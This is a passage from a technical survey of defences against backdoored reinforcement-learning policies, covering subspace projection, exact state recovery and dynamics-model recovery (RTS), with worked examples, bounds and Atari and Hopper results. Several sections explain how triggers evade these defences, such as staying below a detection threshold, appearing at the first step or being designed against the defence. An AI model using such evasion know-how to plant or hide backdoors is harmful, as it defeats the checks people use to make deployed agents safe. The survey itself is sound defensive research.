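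The argument can be repaired. Let B(s) be the set of all inputs that the policy might receive, *after recovery*, when the true state is s. Zhang and colleagues' inequality then limits the loss of the defended policy. If an attacker shows the trigger at a single step, and the defence notices it, the policy receives a prediction made from the previous clean state, and the trigger has no influence on it. The loss then depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Two cases make B(s) larger:

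- During a series of triggered steps, each prediction rests on earlier predictions, and errors can build up.
- The defence steps in only when the observation differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, so a trigger that stays below the threshold reaches the policy.

The repaired bound is still as loose as the original. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0 or 1, so one wrong action in one state makes the guarantee useless. The inequality does support Chen and colleagues' decision to train their model to preserve the policy's actions as well as predict states.

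### What exact recovery buys

If B(s) contains only s itself, the bound is zero, and the defender does not need the bound at all. Let g be a map that the defender applies to each observation, and let F be a class of triggers that includes "no trigger". Suppose that g(s + f) = s for every true state s that the policy reaches in the clean environment and every f in F. Then a run under attack matches a clean run step by step:

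1. Both runs draw their first true state from the same distribution.
2. The policy receives g(s + f) = s, so it chooses its action exactly as in the clean run.
3. The reward and the next true state depend only on s and the action, so they also follow the same distribution as in the clean run.

The same argument applies at every step, so the expected return under attack equals the clean return for every trigger in F, even if the attacker times the trigger or varies it from step to step. The worst-case return over F is therefore the clean return, and nobody has to search for it. It also doesn't matter that the attacker can write the policy, because the planted behaviour lies outside the clean states and the policy never receives an observation from there.

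*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives similar guarantees for some classifiers and other learned functions. Its methods remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it, and they rely on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot choose. For example, if the correct function h is linear, then h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r), so a defender can pick a random r and query the suspect model at x + r and r, but never at x. Each query on its own looks random, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely change either answer.

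Exact recovery is possible only if no two true states can produce the same observation. In the lane example, a map that resets the spare reading to 0 recovers the state from any trigger in that reading. If the attacker could also shift the position by 1.6, a car at −0.8 would look the same as a car at 0.8, and no map could recover both positions correctly. Rathbun and colleagues' formal definition uses an inverse of the trigger function, which turns a triggered state back into the original. Their attacker doesn't need to compute the inverse because the simulator already holds the original state, but a defender would have to compute it. When a trigger overwrites part of the image, an inverse may not exist. If a white square covers the only pixels that show where the ball is, many different true states give the same screen, and the defender has to use earlier frames to tell them apart.

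A defence can also work without recovering the true state exactly. In their proof, Bharti and colleagues use a map g with the weaker property g(s + f) = g(s), which means its output is the same with and without the trigger but may differ from s. Triggers in the class then have no effect on the return, and the only loss in return comes from the policy acting on g(s) instead of s. A defender can measure that loss in the clean environment without seeing a trigger.

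## Recovery by projection onto a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues recover the true state with an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of each observation that lies along the directions in which clean states normally vary and deletes the rest. If the trigger lies entirely in the deleted part, it has no effect on the projected state, though that state may differ slightly from the true one. From this they derived an upper bound on how much an attacker can reduce the agent's return.

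### A robot with two readings

Suppose a small robot reports its speed and its motor current, each as a deviation from its usual value. The two rise and fall together on a level floor. Four clean readings, (4, 3), (−4, −3), (8, 6) and (−8, −6), all lie on one line.

For states with thousands of coordinates nobody can see such a line, but a covariance matrix reveals it. When the average state is zero, each entry of the matrix is the average product of two coordinates. Here the average squared speed is 40, the average squared current is 22.5, and the average of speed times current is 30, so the matrix has the rows (40, 30) and (30, 22.5). Its eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue gives the variance of the clean states along that direction. The robot's matrix has two:

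- u₁ = (0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue 62.5
- u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 0

The safe subspace E consists of all combinations of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With d = 1, it is the line along u₁. The remaining eigenvectors span the complement, written E⊥, which is perpendicular to E. The projection of a state onto E is

Proj_E(s) = (u₁ · s) u₁ + … + (u_d · s) u_d,

where u · s multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.

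Let the true state be (4, 3), and let the attacker add the trigger (−3, 4), which points along u₂. The policy would observe (1, 7). The defence computes 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 and passes on 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which is the true state.

An attacker who falsifies only the current could use the trigger (0, 5), which is as long as (−3, 4) but has a length of 4 along u₂ and 3 along u₁. The observed state is then (4, 8), the defence computes 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 8, and the policy receives (6.4, 4.8). In *ORAN-DEFEND*, a replication on controllers for mobile phone networks, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap between a trigger and the safe subspace by the share of the trigger's length that lies outside the subspace. This share is 1 for (−3, 4) and 0.8 for (0, 5).

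The point (6.4, 4.8) lies on the line, so it looks like a normal reading from a faster robot. A backdoor planted away from the line will not respond to it. But if the policy correctly brakes whenever the speed reading exceeds 6, the robot now brakes when the true reading is 4, so a partly removed trigger can still do harm through the policy's normal behaviour.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bharti and colleagues consider states made of D real numbers, a finite list of actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions.

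**Bounded clean support** requires every state that an optimal policy visits in the clean environment to lie within some fixed distance of the safe subspace. The clean states must also be sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve. A constant K measures how closely they meet this condition.

**A smooth policy that is optimal on clean states.** This is the restriction on the backdoored policy π† described earlier. Its smoothness requirement is a Lipschitz condition,

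‖π†(s) − π†(s′)‖₁ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖₂ for all states s and s′.

Here ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute changes in the action probabilities, and ‖·‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the states. A policy that always takes its top-scoring action violates the condition for every L, because its probabilities jump between 0 and 1 wherever the top action changes. The condition suits a network that samples its actions from probabilities that change gradually with the state.

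The method assumes that at every step the trigger lies entirely in E⊥, the low-variance directions, and that the average length of the observed state does not exceed a constant B. Bharti and colleagues list the restriction of triggers to E⊥ and the need for clean data as limitations.

If the downloaded policy is good but not optimal, the same proof still limits how far the defended policy's return can fall below the original policy's clean return.

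### The algorithm

The defender does the following:

1. Run the suspect policy for n episodes in the clean environment and keep one state from each, so that the samples s₁, …, sₙ are independent.
2. Compute the sample covariance matrix Σₙ = (1/n)(s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ).
3. Find its eigenvectors, sort them by eigenvalue, and keep the first d. They span the estimated safe subspace Eₙ.
4. During deployment, project every observed state onto Eₙ and give the result to the policy, which chooses an action as usual.

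The formulas assume that clean states average to zero, which is rarely true of raw data. Uddin and colleagues subtract the sample mean before projecting and add it back afterwards.

The proof also requires that states be sampled with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ at step t, matching the discounting of rewards. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of the total weight, so a defender who sampled this way would collect few states from late in a long episode, where the scene may look quite different.

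### The theorem

Let V\* be the best possible return in the clean environment, and let V(π, f) be the return of a policy π when the attacker uses the trigger function f. Write π_E for the policy that acts on the exact projection, and π_Eₙ for the one that acts on the estimated projection. Given enough clean samples, with probability at least 1 − p,

V\* − V(π_Eₙ, f) ≤ [L / (1 − γ)²] · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ξ.

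The λs under the root are the eigenvalues of the discarded directions. Their sum, the discarded variance, is the average squared distance between a clean state and the safe subspace. This part of the bound is an approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data. The tolerance ξ covers the estimation error, which the defender can reduce by collecting more samples.

To prove this, Bharti and colleagues split the loss into three terms. Since the backdoored policy is optimal in the clean environment, V\* equals its clean value V(π†), and

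V\* − V(π_Eₙ, f) = [V(π†) − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V(π_E, f)] + [V(π_E, f) − V(π_Eₙ, f)].

In order, the brackets hold the approximation term, the trigger term and the estimation term.

**The trigger term is zero.** Projection is linear, so

Proj_E(s + f) = Proj_E(s) + Proj_E(f) = Proj_E(s).

The last step holds because f is perpendicular to E, so its projection onto E is zero. The policy therefore receives the same input whether or not the attacker is active, however large the trigger is, and runs with and without the trigger match step by step, as they do under exact recovery.

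**The approximation term comes from acting on slightly altered clean states.** At one step, replacing s by its projection changes the action probabilities by at most L times the distance between the two. Each action leads to a future return between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the change lowers the expected return by at most L/(1 − γ) times that distance. This loss can occur at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The square root in the theorem comes from bounding the average distance by the square root of the average squared distance.

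A slightly more careful calculation would halve this part of the bound. Moving all probability from one action to another changes the probabilities by 2 in total but lowers the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), which is half of what the proof allows for.

**The estimation term arises because the estimated subspace Eₙ is tilted relative to the true subspace E.** A trigger perpendicular to E is usually not quite perpendicular to Eₙ, so projecting onto Eₙ leaves part of it in the state. With a tilt of one degree, the remaining part has length up to 0.09 for a trigger of length 5 and up to 4.45 for a trigger of length 255. Because this remainder grows with the trigger's length, the theorem needs the limit B on the average length of observed states. The estimation term is at most BL/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible distance between the two projections of a vector of length 1.

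Standard results on random matrices then show how many samples keep this term below ξ:

n ≥ C · d B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² (D + log(2/p)) / [Δ² (1 − γ)⁴ ξ²].

Here C is an unspecified constant, ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix, and Δ = λ_d − λ_{d+1} is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue the defender keeps and the largest it discards. If this gap is small, sampling noise can easily swap a safe direction for a discarded one. The shorter formula in the abstract, D/((1 − γ)⁴ξ²), omits d, B, L and Δ.

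The same steps give a bound for triggers that lie partly inside the safe subspace. If the part inside has an average length of at most b at every step, the trigger term is at most Lb/(1 − γ)² instead of zero. At L = 1 and γ = 0.99, an inside part of length 0.001 adds up to 10 to the possible loss, and one of length 0.01 adds up to 100, which is the most that any policy could earn.

### When the bound is informative

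A bound on the loss is useful only if it is below the highest possible return. For L = 1 and an estimation error of zero, the theorem gives these figures:

| Discarded variance | Typical distance of a clean state from the subspace | Loss bound at γ = 0.99 (highest return 100) | Loss bound at γ = 0.9 (highest return 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
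| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 |

At γ = 0.99, a discarded variance of 0.000001 guarantees the defended policy at least 90% of the highest return, if an optimal policy can earn all of it, but a variance of 0.0001 gives no guarantee. If the robot's clean readings strayed from their line by about 0.1, the bound would be 1,000, although the difference would hardly affect a policy that works with speeds between −8 and 8. The proof assumes that each small change has the worst possible consequence at every step, and in most tasks the consequences are much milder.

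The value L = 1 may also be optimistic. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, estimated that the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network trained to play Pong was at least 738. They measured the network's outputs instead of its action probabilities, so this is not the L of the theorem, but it suggests that L can be large. With L = 738, the discarded variance would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹² to keep the loss bound at 10. Barbara and colleagues also trained networks with a constant of at most 20 that played Pong as well as the ordinary one. Training such a network would help a defender who could train a policy, but a user who downloads a policy has to accept its L.

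A small L forces the attacker to use a large trigger, but it does not make a policy safe by itself. To switch the policy from being certain of one action to being certain of another, a trigger must change the probabilities by 2 in total, so its length must be at least 2/L. With L = 1 and brightness running from 0 to 1, a single changed pixel has a length of at most 1, so it cannot do this. A white 6-by-6 square on a black background has a length of √36 = 6, which is enough. Smaller triggers can change the most likely action when the policy is undecided. If it goes right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3, a total change of 0.4 makes the two equally likely, and a length of 0.4/L may be enough.

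To combine the two conditions, let v be the discarded variance. The approximation error is below the highest return only if L√v is less than 1 − γ. In that case, a trigger that completely flips an action must be more than 2/(1 − γ) times as long as √v, the typical distance of a clean state from the subspace. At γ = 0.99, this is a factor of 200. So wherever the theorem guarantees anything, a simple alarm that measures each observation's distance from the subspace would catch nearly all such triggers and rarely go off by mistake. Uddin and colleagues add such an alarm to the projection. The projection is still useful because an alarm alone does not determine the policy's next action.

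### Boxing: a trigger in an unused byte

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, using backdoored policies that they trained themselves by tampering with the rewards. In Boxing, the policy receives 32 bytes: eight bytes of the game's memory from each of the last four time steps. When the trigger set the unused byte to 255, the policy's boxer walked up to its opponent and let itself be hit without fighting back.

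The defender collected between 1 and 24 clean samples and kept every eigenvector with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. With enough samples this gave d = 24. Each result came from four trials of five episodes. The defended policy's score under attack rose with the number of samples until it matched the policy's clean score.

This trigger fits the assumption exactly. Since the byte is zero in every clean sample, its row and column in the sample covariance matrix contain only zeros, so every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has a zero in that position. Projecting onto these eigenvectors sets the byte to zero, whatever its value. One clean sample is enough for this. A defender who noticed the unused byte could have reset it to zero without computing eigenvectors.

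The score must therefore rise for a different reason. A covariance matrix computed from n samples has at most n positive eigenvalues, so with five samples the projection keeps at most five of the 24 directions in which the state varies. The policy is then safe from the trigger but has lost most of its information about the game. The Boxing experiment shows how many samples are needed to preserve ordinary play, but it hardly tests whether the method can separate a trigger from the game.

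The experiment also shows how far the theory is from practice. With D = 32, d = 24, γ = 0.99, a loss of at most 10, a failure probability of 5%, and every other quantity in the sample formula set to 1, the theorem's guarantee requires about 860 million samples. The experiment needed at most 24. When clean states lie exactly in a 24-dimensional subspace, 24 linearly independent samples determine it exactly, leaving no estimation error. The theorem covers much noisier data and does not exploit this exact structure.

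### Breakout: a patch on the screen

The Breakout policy received the latest four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, so D = 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224. The trigger, a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top left of the playing area, made the paddle stand still. The defender used between 2,048 and 36,864 clean samples, again with four trials of five episodes for each setting. With enough samples, the defended policy regained its clean score, and in a published example, projection removed the square from the screen.

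Bharti and colleagues chose d = 20,000, near where the eigenvalues dropped sharply. The roughly 8,200 directions left out each had an eigenvalue below 10⁻¹⁰, so their total variance is below about 0.0000008. At γ = 0.99, this limits the approximation error to about 9 times L, where the highest possible return is 100. The guarantee would be meaningful for a policy with L near 1, but if L is above 11, the limit exceeds the highest possible return and guarantees nothing.

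Breakout is a better test than Boxing because the patch occupies ordinary screen positions, and nothing ensures that it lies exactly in E⊥. But Breakout scores vary so much that 20 games per setting are only enough to establish large effects, such as the defence turning a disastrous score into a good one. A 10% loss could easily go undetected.

Collecting enough samples could be a problem outside a simulator. The theorem requires taking one state from each episode, which means playing 36,864 episodes. A robot whose episodes last ten minutes would need 256 days. Bharti and colleagues found that about twice as many correlated samples, taken from the same episodes, also worked in both games. A camera that records ten images per second would produce that many in about two hours, but those images may be too similar to cover everything the robot will see later.

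### Choosing the number of dimensions

The theorem treats d as known, but in practice the defender has to estimate it. In both games, the defended policy's score under attack fell when d was too low or too high.

The projection deletes information that the policy needs if the subspace dimension d is too low, and can let the trigger through if d is too high, because the subspace then includes directions in which clean states hardly vary. In Boxing, the 25th eigenvector has an eigenvalue of practically zero. Many directions share this eigenvalue, so the computed eigenvector is an arbitrary one of them and may involve the trigger byte. At d = 32 the projection returns every observation unchanged, so the defence has no effect.

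Raising d enlarges the safe subspace and shrinks E⊥, which makes the assumption about triggers more restrictive, so the guarantee covers fewer triggers. The bound does not reflect this loss of coverage. Raising d always reduces the approximation error, so a defender who looked only at the formula would keep every direction.

Bharti and colleagues set d just before the first big drop in the eigenvalues. This works when there is a clear drop, as in their two games. Their cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ also depends on units. If a defender measures brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every eigenvalue grows by a factor of about 65,000, and a fixed cut-off may keep more directions. The bound does not depend on units, because L shrinks by the same factor by which typical distances grow.

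A defender could also choose d by trial, running the policy on projected states in the clean environment for several values of d. The smallest d that preserves the clean score leaves the least room for triggers. This method needs no knowledge of L or of the trigger, and it measures the approximation term directly instead of relying on a loose bound.

### Results from other researchers

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) reproduced the Breakout result only in part. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, they found that projection with d = 20,000 and 32,768 samples neutralised a plain white square but failed against a trigger that looked like a missing tile.

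The *BehaviorGuard* experiments were less favourable. They measured average scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, projection | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

Projection helped under attack in all three games, but it reduced the clean score by about half or more. In Breakout and Seaquest, the defended policy scored about the same with and without the trigger, as expected if the trigger term is near zero, so most of the loss in those games probably came from distorted inputs. In Space Invaders, the defended policy did noticeably better with the trigger than without it, which the theory does not explain.

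A shortage of clean data may have caused much of the damage. *BehaviorGuard* appears to have given the projection only ten clean episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. This gives no more than 20,000 states, many of them nearly identical, while Bharti and colleagues used up to 36,864 states from separate episodes. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to projection, but it shows what may happen when a user collects too little data.

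Projection does worse when the attacker chooses the trigger more carefully. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that in the game Q\*bert, projection cut the success rate of a plain trigger to 18% while keeping the return high, but no eigenvalue cut-off worked against an attacker who had prepared for the defence. In *TooBadRL* (2025), projection weakened an attack by less than 6% on each of four simulated control tasks. One of them was Pendulum, whose standard version describes the state with only three numbers, all of which vary in ordinary use, so there is no unused direction in which a trigger could be separated from the true state.

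### Computing cost

The defender finds the eigenvectors once, which takes on the order of D³ operations. Each projection takes about D² operations, so the total for T steps of deployment grows as D³ + T·D². This computation is trivial for Boxing. For Breakout, D³ is about 22 trillion and D² is about 800 million, and the covariance matrix fills about 6 gigabytes in double precision.

A projection can take less computation if the defender stores only the d eigenvectors and multiplies by them twice, as Uddin and colleagues do. Their states have 160 coordinates and their safe subspace has 20 dimensions, so this reduces the work per step from 25,600 multiplications to 6,400. This method would not help in Breakout, where d is so close to D that multiplying twice takes longer than multiplying once by the full matrix.

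Reported running times vary widely. Vyas and colleagues needed several days for Breakout, longer than it had taken to train the agent. In the *BehaviorGuard* experiments, preparation took 0.93 hours, and deployment took 1.29 hours, compared with 14 minutes for the undefended policy. Running five to six times slower would not matter in a turn-based game, but it could matter for a robot that has to react within a few hundredths of a second.

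## Recovery by predicting the next state

Projection processes each observation separately, so it cannot remove a trigger that makes one ordinary state look like another. In Pendulum, an upright pendulum is an ordinary observation, but it must be false if the pendulum was hanging still a twentieth of a second earlier and the motor did nothing. Chen and colleagues' 2023 defence, Recovery Triggered States (RTS), uses this kind of evidence to determine when to replace an observation with a prediction. The prediction comes from a dynamics model, a learned function that gives the next state from the current state and action.

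RTS was apparently the first defence to use a dynamics model against backdoors, but the idea came from work on state-perturbation attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) predicted the next screen of Atari games to defend against such attacks. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) also detected altered observations and then repaired them.

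### The algorithm

The defender first runs the suspect policy in the clean environment and records each state, the action taken and the state that followed. Chen and colleagues added random noise to about 1% of the actions to make the data more varied. A small neural network with two hidden layers then learns to predict the next state. During deployment, the defence works as follows:

1. The policy receives the first observation, unchecked, and acts on it.
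2. The environment moves to its next true state. The attacker may alter what the policy is about to observe.
3. The dynamics model predicts this state from the last state the policy received and the action it took.
4. If the straight-line distance between prediction and observation exceeds a threshold H, the policy receives the prediction. Otherwise it receives the observation.
5. The policy acts, and the process continues from step 2.

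With a well-chosen threshold, most clean observations reach the policy unchanged. Projection alters every observation, and *BehaviorGuard* attributes projection's poor scores to this. After an alarm, the next prediction starts from the previous prediction.

### The two-part training loss

An ordinary dynamics model learns by minimising the distance between the predicted and the actual next state,

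‖sₜ − T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖₂,

where T is the model. Chen and colleagues call this a single-objective model. A policy can react strongly to small changes in its input, so even an accurate prediction may lead to the wrong action. They therefore add a second term:

‖sₜ − T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖₂ + ‖aₜ − π(T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))‖₂.

The second term compares the action the policy took in the true state with the action it would take in the predicted state. A model trained on both terms is called a dual-objective model.

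The standard way to train a network is to calculate how a small change in its output would affect the loss. For the second term, this means calculating how the policy's action would change, so the defender needs the policy's weights or a slower way to estimate the same quantity from many queries. Training the single-objective model requires only recorded states and actions. The two terms also have different units, so weighting them equally is an arbitrary choice that may suit one robot better than another.

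### The Hopper experiments

Chen and colleagues tested RTS on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with a backdoored policy they trained themselves. They saved the policy after 500,000 and 800,000 training steps and tested both versions. The dynamics model learned from 50,000 transitions, less than seven minutes of simulated hopping. They estimate that training an agent for this task from recorded data takes 10 to 20 million transitions.

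In one set of tests the attacker showed the trigger at one step in every twenty, and in another at two consecutive steps in every twenty. The average returns were:

| Condition | 500,000 steps, one triggered | 500,000 steps, two triggered | 800,000 steps, one triggered | 800,000 steps, two triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,523 | 1,523 | 2,994 | 2,994 |
| Attack, no defence | 1,247 | 112 | 998 | 64 |
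| Attack, single-objective model | 1,526 | 113 | 2,214 | 679 |
| Attack, dual-objective model | 1,516 | 1,341 | 3,113 | 3,085 |

With one triggered step, the younger policy did equally well with either model. With two triggered steps, the single-objective model was useless for this policy, while the dual-objective model preserved 88% of the clean return. For the older policy, the dual-objective model was clearly better in both tests. The policy's returns with this model slightly exceeded the clean return, probably because of chance variation between episodes.

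The abstract reports that RTS limited the loss of reward to 1.41%, which appears to be an average over all four tests. With the dual-objective model, the two policies kept on average 101.7% of their clean return under one-step attacks and 95.49% under two-step attacks, for a mean of about 98.59%, or a loss of 1.41%. In this average, gains of 3% and 4% for the older policy offset much of a 12% loss for the younger one. If returns above the clean level are counted as 100%, the average loss is about 3.1%.

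Even 3.1% would be an excellent result, but it comes from one robot, one training run and attacks that lasted at most two steps.

### A state that leads to the right action

The better defender was worse at predicting states. Chen and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions were from the true states, and how far the policy's actions on the predictions were from its actions on the true states:

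| Policy and model | Average state error | Average action error |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 steps, single-objective | 0.1715 | 0.3525 |
| 500,000 steps, dual-objective | 0.3125 | 0.0796 |
| 800,000 steps, single-objective | 0.4099 | 0.7043 |
| 800,000 steps, dual-objective | 0.6304 | 0.3941 |

For the younger policy, the second loss term increased the state error by 82% and reduced the action error by 77%. A Hopper action is three numbers between −1 and 1, so two actions can be at most about 3.46 apart. The action error therefore fell from about 10% of this maximum to about 2%.

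RTS with the dual-objective model finds a state that leads the policy to nearly the same action as the true state would, without really recovering the true state. For the current step, this is just as good. For example, if a car is 0.8 to the left of the lane's centre and the model puts it at 0.6, a policy that steers right in both positions will still steer correctly.

However, the next prediction may start from 0.6. In training, every prediction starts from a true state, so neither loss term measures how well the model predicts from its own output. A larger state error also makes triggers harder to detect, because the defender must set a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. A defender could train both models, using the single-objective one to check observations and the dual-objective one to replace them. Chen and colleagues used the same model for both.

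### How prediction errors build up

When a model predicts from its own predictions, small errors can grow into large ones, a problem researchers call compounding error. The following invented example shows how it affects a defended robot.

Let x be how far a robot leans from upright. Without correction, the lean grows by 20% at each step, so

x′ = 1.2x + a,

where a is the policy's action. The policy chooses a = −0.7x. With accurate observations, the lean therefore halves at each step and the robot stays upright. The dynamics model is nearly perfect, but each prediction is too high by 0.01.

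Now the attacker shows a trigger at every step, and the defence detects it each time. The policy acts on the predicted lean p, so the robot and the model both receive the action −0.7p. Subtracting the robot's equation from the model's gives

p′ − x′ = 1.2(p − x) + 0.01.

The action cancels out of the gap between the predicted lean and the true one, so the policy can correct a lean that it observes but cannot affect this gap. The gap grows by 20% at every step, plus a new error of 0.01, and reaches 1.87 after twenty triggered steps. If the robot started upright, the predicted lean is then a harmless 0.02, while the true lean is about 1.85 in the other direction.

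In general, if errors grow by a factor L per step and each prediction adds a new error ε, the total after n steps is ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With ε = 0.01, the result depends heavily on L:

| Triggered steps in a row | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
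| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 1.867 |

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found a similar pattern in experiments. The error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew rapidly as a system approached instability. How long RTS can protect an agent therefore depends mostly on the task. A robot arm that comes to rest when its motors stop may tolerate a long attack, but a robot that has to balance probably cannot.

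The defence can also reject accurate observations after the attack ends. Suppose the threshold in the example is 0.1. After six triggered steps, the next prediction is off by 0.129. The attacker stops and the observation is accurate, but it differs from the prediction by more than 0.1, so the defence rejects it. The error keeps growing, and the defence rejects every accurate observation for the rest of the episode. The published algorithm has no step that would stop these rejections.

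In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) designed a driving agent that avoids this problem. It uses a world model, which is a larger kind of dynamics model that also compresses images and keeps a memory. The agent also rejects suspicious images and acts on its predictions instead. But it judges each image by how badly the model reconstructs it, without using the memory, so drifting predictions cannot cause it to reject a good image. When it accepts an image again, it resets its memory to match that image.

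In simulated driving, this agent scored higher than three alternatives under glare, blocked views and other kinds of noise. Corrupting more of the images generally harmed all the agents more than corrupting them more strongly, as one would expect if long gaps between good images are the main danger. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test backdoors. A small patch might pass their check, because it rejects an image only if the average error is five standard deviations above normal, and changing nine of 7,056 pixels hardly affects the average.

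Better training can also slow the growth of errors:

- Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once. This could suit RTS, because the defender knows the last accepted state and every action since then.
- *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) keeps the one-step model but trains it on its errors several steps ahead.
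- *Live in the Moment* (2022) reports that on Hopper, errors built up much more slowly in a model adapted to the current policy. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to collect data with the suspect policy itself. The drawback is that such data contain few of the unusual states that the robot may reach after a missed trigger.

### Triggers that pass the check

Whether a trigger passes depends on its length r and the model's prediction error e at that step. The distance RTS measures is between r − e and r + e, so the trigger certainly passes if r + e is at most H, and RTS certainly detects it if r − e is greater than H.

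Chen and colleagues report that their model's error is within 4. A defender who wanted no false alarms would set the threshold H at about 4, so a trigger of length 3 would go undetected at the average errors in the table above. Hopper's state includes joint angles in radians, and a change of 3 radians is almost half a turn. A lower threshold would catch more triggers, but the policy would act on predictions more often when nobody is attacking.

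Prediction errors on clean states also vary with the situation. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that these errors tend to rise later in an episode and when a robot touches the ground, so a single threshold is too strict at some moments and too lax at others.

Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments. One of them uses the prediction error of a single dynamics model, which is essentially the check in RTS. They measured the probability that a detector scores a faulty step higher than the same moment of a clean run, where 0.5 is chance. The RTS-like detector scored 0.911, and the best scored 0.958. The faults were noisy or dead sensors, sudden shifts in the readings and stuck motors, rather than backdoor triggers, which might be easier or harder to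 detect.

Much of the best detector's advantage came from averaging its scores over twenty steps. Averaging would not help RTS much, because a recovery defence has to react before the policy acts. Two triggered steps in twenty were enough to reduce Hopper's return from 2,994 to 64.

An attacker may also choose alterations that look physically plausible. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found that a learned detector rarely flagged false observations consistent with the environment's dynamics.

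RTS has no defence against a trigger at the first step, because there is no earlier state to predict from. In Bharti and colleagues' toy process, the agent lost nearly all its return after one trigger at the first step. RTS also bases its next prediction on the false observation. If the attacker then stops, RTS may reject the accurate observation that follows. If the trigger stays and the model predicts that it will, the prediction matches the observation and RTS does not detect the trigger. Where episodes always begin in similar states, a defender could at least compare the first observation with clean starting states.

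### Random environments and wrong models

RTS makes a single prediction, which is a problem when several things could happen next. Suppose a car ahead is equally likely to move one metre left or one metre right. A prediction halfway between is wrong by one metre in either case. The threshold must therefore exceed one metre, which lets through any trigger that shifts the car's apparent position by less than the margin above one metre. If the defence replaces the observed state with its prediction, it gives the policy a position that the car is never in.

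A model can instead predict a range of outcomes, but this made little difference in Mittag and colleagues' comparison. A detector based on several such models scored 0.917, compared with 0.911 for the single-prediction detector. The test environments may not have been random enough to show a larger benefit.

A large gap between prediction and observation may mean that the observation is false, or that the model is wrong, for example because it was trained on data from dry ground and the robot has stepped onto ice. RTS always treats the observation as false, so in the second case it would discard accurate readings when the robot most needs them. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead treats a large gap as a sign that the model has become unreliable, and makes the robot more cautious. Caution may be the better response when the defender cannot tell the two causes apart,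 provided that the robot can slow down or stop safely.

### Image inputs

All of RTS's published results are for Hopper, whose state is a short list of numbers. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing actions instead of states. The defence would raise an alarm if the policy chose a different action for the predicted image than for the observed one. This test could also catch triggers in Hopper that are too small for the distance check to detect.

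Experiments by Lin and colleagues in 2017 suggest that such a test can work. They trained a network on a million frames from each of five Atari games to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. When the policy's action probabilities on the predicted and observed frames differed too much, the policy acted on the predicted frame. The agents kept most of their reward even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. In Pong, more accurate frame prediction led to better detection.

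Backdoor triggers are probably harder for this method to detect than the faint perturbations it was built for. Lin and colleagues' network predicts from the observed frames, including those that the attacker has altered. A perturbation designed to mislead the policy has little effect on the prediction network, but a white square is large enough for both networks to detect. A prediction network that has learned that most of the screen stays the same may copy the square into its prediction. The policy would then choose the same bad action on the predicted and observed frames, so the method would raise no alarm. RTS avoids this as long as it detects the trigger when it first appears, because it then predicts from its own clean output.

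Image models can also lose small but important details. If a predicted Breakout screen lacks the ball, only a few of its 7,056 pixels are wrong, but the policy cannot play. This is a good reason to also train image models with the action term. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, the RTS-like detector got its lowest score, 0.821, on a simplified version of Breakout, the only environment with image observations.

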